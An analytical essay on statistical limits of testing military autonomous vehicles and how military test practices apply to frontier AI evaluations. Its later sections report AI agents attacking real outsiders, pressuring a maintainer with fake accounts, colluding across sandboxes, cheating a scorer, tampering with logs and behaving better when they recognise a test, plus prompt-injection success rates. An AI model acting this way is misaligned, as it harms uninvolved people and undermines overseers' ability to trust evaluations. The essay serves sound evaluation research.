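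Regression tests help settle the doubt, especially if they allow no failures. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues point out that adding a case to such a test can never make it easier to pass. But a team can raise a percentage score by adding easy pictures. If a programme kept every input that had ever fooled its model and required each new version to get them all right, its test would never become easier, though passing it would still reveal little about inputs nobody had yet found.

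### When the runs resemble one another

If a truck handles a stretch of track well at ten in the morning, it will probably handle the same stretch well at eleven. The second run adds some evidence, but less than a run somewhere else would.

Failures cluster in the same way. Salako and Zhao give the example of an autonomous car that makes a series of mistakes because driving conditions have suddenly changed. Software can also fail repeatedly because the first failure corrupted its internal state. To describe clustering, they use a model with two numbers: x, the overall failure rate, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n successes in a row is then

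(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

When λ equals x, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the formula reduces to the simple one for independent runs.

A series of successful runs can prove much less when failures cluster. A vehicle that fails on 1 per cent of independent runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure. If nine failures in ten are followed by another, failures come in streaks of about ten, and a vehicle with the same overall failure rate has a 73 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate after 300 successes then rises from 1 per cent to about 8.8 per cent, so the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 33 independent ones.

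The value of 0.9 for λ is invented, and nobody has published enough data to estimate λ for any of the allied trials. But runs on one range, in one season, with one red team and one set of operators, have a lot in common. Spreading 100 runs over five ranges would probably teach testers more than 300 runs on one. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic".

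In their other paper, Salako and Zhao conclude that, in some circumstances, a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. They also conclude that if testers start with too little confidence in a system, a long enough series of good results will lower it further. This is because an unreliable system could also produce a long unbroken streak of successes if its runs were nearly copies of one another. A few failures, each with successes on either side, are evidence that the runs differ.

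*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows how a single failure weakens the case for a system's reliability. Until software fails, testers can assign some probability to its having no faults at all, which sets a minimum probability that it will keep working indefinitely. One failure removes that minimum. A short hand-written program might well be free of faults, but a model that recognises vehicles in pictures almost certainly makes some mistakes, so its testers can hardly rely on that minimum even after a perfect trial.

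### What simulation adds

Simulation can help make up for the shortage of runs. Computers can complete thousands of simulated missions for the cost of a few real ones, and can repeat a run exactly. They also make adaptive testing practical, because a search program can adjust each run based on the last. But the February guidebook notes that the tools for this kind of automated search all depend on testers already having an accredited simulator, one that an authority has approved for the purpose.

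Approval should depend on how well the simulator predicts real runs, and measuring that takes real runs, which are in short supply. Whenever a real run fails, either its simulated version fails too or the simulator has wrongly predicted a success. The real failure rate therefore can't exceed the simulated failure rate plus the rate of wrongly predicted successes. If testers compare 30 real runs with their simulated versions and find no wrongly predicted successes, the rate of those errors could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even a million simulated runs without a failure would not bring the bound on the real failure rate below that. To get it below 1 in 1,000 this way, testers would need about 2,995 real runs for comparison, as many as they would need without a simulator.

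Testers can check a simulator more thoroughly by comparing more than success and failure. If they record a truck's position, speed and braking distance every second, they can compare thousands of measurements with the simulator's results, and physics gives good reason to expect the simulator to be right between the measured points. This works much less well for a learned vision model, which may react to differences between simulated and real pictures that no person would notice.

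A convincing validation would compare the simulator with real runs not used to build it, including runs under attack and runs that failed. A simulator that correctly predicts only successes is of little use for finding a vehicle's limits. Testers would also have to repeat the comparison after changing the camera or retraining the model, since a new model may be sensitive to details that did not affect the old one.

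A failure in simulation needs less supporting evidence than a success. A program that searches for failures will find some caused by errors in the simulator as well as some caused by faults in the vehicle, but testers can often tell them apart by recreating the situation once or twice on a real range.

The Pentagon has recognised the need for rules on validating simulations. In *Operational Test & Evaluation Considerations for Emerging Technologies*, Schmidt, then director of DOT&E, listed a manual on the subject among several that were about to appear. Progress on tools has been slower. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, still recommended that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of adversaries, so that each programme would not have to build its own. In a set of model practices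 for military AI, CNAS (2024) had also proposed that test plans state how far they rely on simulation and how testers will validate it.

### What became of the 2023 recommendations

The National Academies committee examined many of these problems when the Air Force asked it to study how to test AI under operational conditions. It found that the service was testing AI with improvised methods that differed from project to project, and concluded that the Air Force could not yet successfully incorporate AI into its systems. In October 2023, the Pentagon's own test office warned that the armed services might field AI before testers could define an adequate test (Alexander, 2023, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*).

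No public audit appears to have gone through the committee's recommendations one by one, but later audits and announcements cover several of them.

Progress is clearest in written guidance. The committee noted that DOT&E had published no formal department-wide guidance on testing AI. Manual 5000.101 provided it in December 2024, though it excludes generative AI and some other methods. The two guidebooks followed in 2025.

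Progress on red teams, training and data is partial. The committee wanted the Air Force to set up its own team to attack AI systems and to pay for repairs to whatever it found. SABER is building such a team, but at DARPA and without money for repairs. *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator* (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a two-week AI workshop for test pilots and engineers in August 2025. The workshop is a start toward what the committee requested, which was education at every level and career-long tracking of people with AI skills. The Air Force Test Center is also building a system to connect its test data, tools and teams (Cloys, *AFTC modernizes test with next-gen data ecosystem*).

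The committee's main organisational proposal was a senior "champion" for AI testing with authority across the Air Force. There is no public sign that the service has appointed one. It planned to open an AI Center of Excellence by the end of 2025, but MeriTalk's *Air Force to Launch AI Center of Excellence* described the center's mission as speeding up the delivery of trustworthy AI, which is different from testing it.

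For systems that keep changing, the committee's most important recommendation was continuous testing, with designers, testers and users working together from the start. The department has done worst on this recommendation. In December 2025, GAO found that the department's policies mostly did not require programmes to involve testers early or test in repeated cycles on the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department fully agreed with seven. The guidebooks advise much of what GAO wanted, but GAO did not assess guidance because programmes are generally free to ignore it.

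Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many of researchers' methods for testing AI do not suit the Pentagon, because one organisation develops a system and another tests it.

The Pentagon has also lost some of its capacity in this area. In 2024 the DOT&E directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies helped sponsor research published that year as the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*. Military Times reported that the reorganisation that began in May 2025 eliminated the directorate. DOT&E also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its testing.

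The Pentagon's inspector general found in November 2024 that plans for carrying out the department's AI strategy were running late (Smith, 2024, *CDAO AI Implementation Plan Called Into Question by DOD OIG*). On June 29, 2026, the inspector general began an evaluation to establish which recommendations from that report and four others remain open (Department of War Office of Inspector General, 2026, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*). The results should show whether the delays continued, though the evaluation covers AI policy generally and not only testing.

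### Finding faults without proving safety

Testers can reply that most trials are not meant to prove a vehicle safe. According to the Department of Defense, the purposes of developmental testing include describing risk as well as measuring performance. On this view, a trial is useful if it helps testers find faults early enough to repair them and tell commanders which dangers deserve the most attention.

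Small trials are good at finding faults. A fault that appears on one run in ten has about a 96 per cent chance of showing up at least once in 30 runs. A single reproducible failure shows that a fault exists, however the runs were sampled, even though 30 successes would be only weak evidence of reliability. The three problems above don't change that. An adaptive red team finds more faults than a random sample would, and a fault found in one version of a model is worth checking for in the next.

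Ranking types of interference by how often they stop a vehicle also takes few runs. If one type stops a truck on 12 of 20 runs and another on 3 of 20, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in 100 such trials, provided the runs were reasonably independent. Engineers would know which type to work on first, even though neither rate would reliably predict how often the truck would stop in a war.

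This is a good argument for trials like TORVICE, whose stated purpose was to identify and resolve vulnerabilities. But it holds only if someone acts on the findings and they reach other programmes. After reviewing 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, GAO recommended in 2026 that each agency require officials to collect the lessons systematically, and all four agreed. The argument also doesn't justify governments presenting a completed trial as evidence that a vehicle is resilient.

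The reply is weaker when the decision is whether to field a system. Under American policy, as the February guidebook summarises it, commanders should be able to use AI with high confidence that it will perform as intended, and a list of repaired faults is not enough to justify that confidence. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's directive requires plans for testing under realistic conditions, including possible adversarial action, and ties the amount of evidence to the potential consequences of a failure. A cheap, unarmed scout drone might reasonably enter service after 30 clean runs and a thorough search for faults, since losing one flight in ten may be tolerable. An uncrewed missile launcher that fired at the wrong target once in ten missions would be unacceptable, and no trial of realistic size could show that its learned parts fail rarely enough. Its safety would have to come mainly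 from limits on what those parts can do, such as a separate check before it fires.

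## Which military test methods carry over to frontier AI

Like militaries with autonomous vehicles, companies that build general-purpose AI models have to decide whether to release a learned system that no test can cover completely. A frontier AI evaluation tests one of the most capable of these models for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour or weak safeguards. Several military practices already have close equivalents in these evaluations, though some rely on assumptions that hold for a supply truck but not for a general-purpose model.

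### Who tests frontier models

Developers do most of the testing and publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card that Anthropic published in November 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested the model's biological and cyber abilities, its responses to harmful requests, its honesty, and its conduct as an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The card also covers tests by two outside organisations.

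Developers set thresholds for the most dangerous abilities. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that a model reaches its "Critical" level for cyber attack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. Other thresholds are vaguer. In a biology exercise, graders estimated that the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed that this did not cross Anthropic's next threshold but complained that nobody knew what number would have.

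The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs tests of its own. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. METR, a research non-profit, measures what AI agents can do and investigates incidents. In November 2026 it estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

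### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. In the worst case Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI reported no real-world harm.

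To see the models' full abilities, AISI had connected the agents to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. It had also misconfigured the challenge, leaving it with no apparent solution, and failed to tell the agents to avoid manipulating people, Cyber Daily reported. AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended, needed that instruction.

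The other incident began on July 8, when OpenAI started a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, according to Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated with METR. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

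Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

### Planted instructions and spoofing

An agent that reads emails, web pages or code may encounter text planted to redirect it, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. This is the closest parallel to spoofing, because the attacker uses a channel the system needs and supplies input that the system accepts as genuine. A misled agent treats the planted text as an instruction, much as a spoofed truck accepts a false position.

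Spoofed satellite signals and malicious instructions planted in text require different defenses. A truck can check its satellite position against the rotation of its wheels, but an AI agent usually has no second sensor to check whether a sentence carries its user's authority. Developers therefore train models to distrust instructions that may not come from the user, and limit what an agent can do without a person's approval.

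The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in recent tests. The results for Opus 5 and most of the comparisons come from The Decoder, and the coding result comes from Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reported OpenAI's figures. VentureBeat reported the figures for the older Opus 4.6. Gray Swan is an outside security firm.

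| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own, October 2026 | Not stated | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, August 2026 | Not stated | 3.77% |
| Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
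| Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The results for Opus 4.6 show why the number of attempts matters. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, about 95 per cent of attackers would get through within 15 attempts. The actual figure was lower even after 200 attempts, so the model's failures presumably clustered, as vehicle failures can, with the model resisting almost every time in some situations and giving way quickly in others.

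Opus 5's recorded rate is zero, but by the formula for runs without a failure, its true rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent. That bound assumes the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what a browser agent meets, and attackers do not choose their attacks at random. The rows from different companies are not comparable, because each company tests differently.

Developers have come much closer to solving the easier version of the problem, where the user types the attack directly. GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99 per cent of these direct attacks. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection as a whole may never be fully solved.

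### Withheld test data

The Pentagon's 2024 manual requires a test dataset that developers cannot see. Outside benchmarks and government institutes' private tests are partial equivalents for frontier AI. Two tests built after the July incidents suggest how much these can matter.

Tests by OpenAI and AISI rank GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in opposite orders. OpenAI's test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permitted scope. OpenAI reported that Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards and Astra in none. AISI's test measures whether a model attacks outsiders during 100 simulated cyber challenges. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32 per cent of runs and Sol in 7 per cent.

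The two tests used different tasks, and neither result measures how often the problem occurs in real use. Astra stated in 89 per cent of AISI's runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have acted differently than it would on the real internet. But anyone who had seen only the developer's figure would have thought the problem was solved. OpenAI was more careful in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding six days after publication that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

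Tests for a language model are harder to keep secret than tests for a vehicle. Developers train on much of the public internet, so any test posted online may end up in the training data. Testers also often have to send their questions to the developer's servers, whereas the Pentagon can test a model on its hidden pictures using its own computer.

A hidden list of attacks also becomes outdated as attackers adapt. Public competitions help because participants keep inventing new attacks. In a joint paper by Gray Swan and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and AISI, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a competition on planted instructions. This cooperation gives the institutes a supply of realistic attacks, but those attacks can no longer serve as a withheld test for any developer that has seen them.

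### Access to training data and models

Outside testers of frontier models get more access than ordinary customers but less than Pentagon testers are due under the department's manual. AISI could read the full chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, for every model in its investigation, but it had no comparable access to the training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours finishing tasks contributed to Mythos 5's conduct, but they call their evidence "relatively indirect" because they lacked that access.

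The investigation at OpenAI shows the value and limits of access. Two METR staff and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific (2026), a blog that republished METR's account. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. It also gave them about $400,000 worth of model use but did not pay them for the report, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

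OpenAI decided what the investigators would examine and asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. A Pentagon test team would not normally let a contractor choose which week of a trial to examine. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

The case for giving frontier AI testers the same access to training is strong, because without it they can describe a fault but can rarely explain it. However, they have less leverage to get that access. The Pentagon can require it by contract because it is buying the vehicle, while AISI and METR are not buying the models and depend largely on agreements with developers. A frontier model's training data is also too large for any tester to read through, so even testers with full access would have to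 search it with software.

### Scoring an attack by effect, time and cost

DARPA's SABER score combines an attack's effect, time and cost. The closest equivalent in the system-card figures is the number of attempts, a rough measure of an attacker's effort. The figures would be more useful if they also recorded time and money. A 2 per cent success rate after 15 attempts is a better result for the defender if a specialist spent a week on each attempt than if an unskilled attacker made little effort.

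Attacks on software are much cheaper to repeat than physical ones, though. Someone has to build an object that fools a truck and put it beside the road, but an attacker can copy a planted instruction onto thousands of web pages almost for free. If each attempt against GPT-6 Sol had an independent 2.87 per cent chance of success, an attacker would need only about 24 attempts for an even chance. Attempts are not independent, so the real number may be much higher, but emails are free to send. OpenAI also has an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which learned to find attacks through self-play, and others could presumably build something similar.

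DARPA's measure of effect carries over badly. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 office tasks whether or not it is attacked, but under attack it also sends the attacker a confidential file in 30 of them. DARPA's formula divides performance under attack by normal performance, which gives 1 here, meaning the attack had no effect. A score for agents would have to count the harm separately from any drop in completed tasks.

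### Retesting after updates

Developers already retest each major model and issue a new model card for it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for malicious use, influence operations and resistance to planted instructions, the same categories it had used for Opus 5. Retesting is useful because a newer model can be worse on one measure. In these tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

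Retesting also matters because a model may get a good result only because of its limitations. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 100 scenarios, but the reasons it gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles rather than moral objections. A more capable successor may overcome those obstacles. The rate of attempts rose from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's doubts about its surroundings complicate the comparison.

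Retesting software is far cheaper than driving a truck round a range again, but it is harder to say what counts as an update. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. Anthropic used such edits to address child safety weaknesses it had found in its June 2026 models. The British military rule of retesting after every update would be sensible to borrow if it also covered changes like these.

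### Assurance cases

AI researchers call their version of an assurance case a safety case. Anthropic publishes arguments of this general kind about the risk that its models act against their developers' intentions. For Mythos 5.2, it presented the argument as changes to the previous one. This format shows which claims need new evidence, but a mistake in the earlier argument can go unnoticed.

The method suits narrow claims best. A team might claim that the agents in a cyber evaluation cannot harm anyone outside it because they have no internet access, cannot work together, and are watched by a monitor that will raise the alarm. Events in 2026 cast doubt on each part of that claim. Some supposedly closed evaluations had a live internet connection, OpenAI's separated agents found a way to communicate, and monitors can miss an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would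 probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning wrongly justified what it was doing.

If a team had written these doubts down beforehand, it would have had to check the connection and look for shared channels. A claim that a general-purpose model is safe to release has many more parts, and nobody can list them all. Much of the evidence for such a claim also comes from the model's own reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

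### Isolated test ranges

Militaries test on ranges so that a runaway vehicle or a jamming signal does not harm anyone outside the range. Frontier AI testers use sandboxes and simulated networks for the same purpose, but in 2026 this isolation repeatedly failed or was missing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. One outside company had built all four evaluations. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then realised it had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

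Military ranges routinely check containment before a trial, and doing so would have prevented those four cases. AISI's incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

A capable AI agent is harder to contain than a truck on a test range, because an agent given an impossible task may well look for a way out. Sandbox designers have to find every escape route before thousands of agents do. Training can help, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 has a lower tendency to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. But a sandbox should still hold when an agent tries to escape.

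Isolation also makes tests less realistic. When AISI replayed its incident with simulated tools, it excluded GPT-6 Astra's results because the model detected the simulation too often for AISI to trust them.

### No bounded mission

British rules require a military team to define in advance where a supply truck will drive and what it will carry. Nobody can do this for a frontier model, because the same model may write a poem, repair a database and book a flight.

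Without that boundary, any single robustness figure is unreliable. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 planted-instruction attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. Through a graphical interface, a run of 200 attempts broke through 78.6 per cent of the time. Neither figure describes the model as a whole, and an average would depend on the mix of tasks people gave it. AISI likewise limits its findings to cyber challenges and offers no evidence on how far they generalise.

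Testers can limit the scope of a test by evaluating a product, such as a coding assistant with fixed tools, instead of the model behind it. Military methods fit much better in that case. This works only as long as users keep to the tested use, and a developer that releases the model to the public gives up most of its control over how people use it.

### Models that recognise a test

A vision model can be overfitted to a test range, but unlike a frontier model, it does not reason about why it is there. AISI distinguishes two ways this reasoning can distort a test result. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in reality, which makes the test overstate the danger. A model that believes its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well, which makes the test understate the danger.

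The second problem makes the most encouraging result in AISI's report hard to interpret. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the later models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether it comes from better training or from the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

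Three thousand test runs without a failure can support a low failure rate for a truck, provided they are a fair sample of its work. If an AI model recognises the test, the same result supports a low failure rate only in tests. The model may behave differently in use, and more runs of the same test would not show whether it does.

Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for observing it perform the task. AISI replayed the incident and added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, which indicated or stated that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm someone, but it attacked in every observed run when AISI let it continue the task. With an explicit note not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

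### Danger from the model's own conduct

Most of the military practices above assume that the danger comes from outside the system, so the red team plays an enemy and the aim is to protect the vehicle. In the July incidents, nobody attacked the models. The models had a task they could not complete by permitted means, and they harmed or tried to harm people who had nothing to do with that task.

Red-teaming for planted instructions would not have found this. A model can resist outside attacks well and still be dangerous. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test when Anthropic released it in June, but it behaved worst in AISI's challenge the following month.

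The engineers who analysed the XQ-58A military aircraft rightly assumed that the neural network flying it might do anything, and judged the safeguards on that basis. AISI's new rule for test environments follows the same logic. The aircraft was an easier case because its network could set only the throttle and a few movements. An agent with a command line has far more ways to act and may work against the safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to tamper with logs.

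### The Pentagon's test of medical chatbots

The Pentagon has also borrowed a test method from frontier AI. In January 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of a crowd-sourced red-teaming exercise, a format that had become popular for testing commercial chatbots. More than 200 military clinicians and health analysts tested three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

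The office avoided the problem of the unbounded mission by specifying two uses and recruiting people who knew them. A doctor reading a summary will notice a dangerous omission that a security specialist would miss. Calculating a failure rate from the 800 findings would require the number of conversations and a check on how many findings were real faults. The office planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future products. These datasets will work best if suppliers never see them.

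The department's binding 2024 manual for operational testing excludes generative AI. In the 2026 defence act, Congress ordered the department to form a team that will develop a common framework for assessing AI models. Until that framework exists, offices can test chatbots as carefully as in the medical exercise, but the manual does not require them to.

### The case for borrowing and the case against

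The best argument for borrowing military test rules is that the most useful ones do not depend on the kind of system being tested. Someone other than the developer should withhold part of the test, examine the training, and choose which week of the records to read. Testers should close the range before the trial starts and confirm that the task has a solution. Several of the failures in 2026 came from skipping basic precautions like these, and correcting them requires no progress in AI research.

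Sceptics can answer that militaries have little proven success to offer. No allied government has published how often a vehicle controlled by machine learning fails under attack, while AI developers publish attack success rates for every major model, sometimes with the number of attempts. Frontier testers can also run and search through far more tests than any military range could host. The formal verdict that a system is fit for its mission carries the most authority in military testing, but it requires a stated mission and a system that behaves the same when nobody is testing it. A similar certificate for a frontier model could persuade governments and customers to trust the model in situations that no one had examined.

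That is a good reason not to adopt the verdict, but a much weaker reason to reject the procedures, which are worth having even if a model detects that it is being tested. A hidden test may then lose much of its value, but a properly closed range still protects the people outside it.
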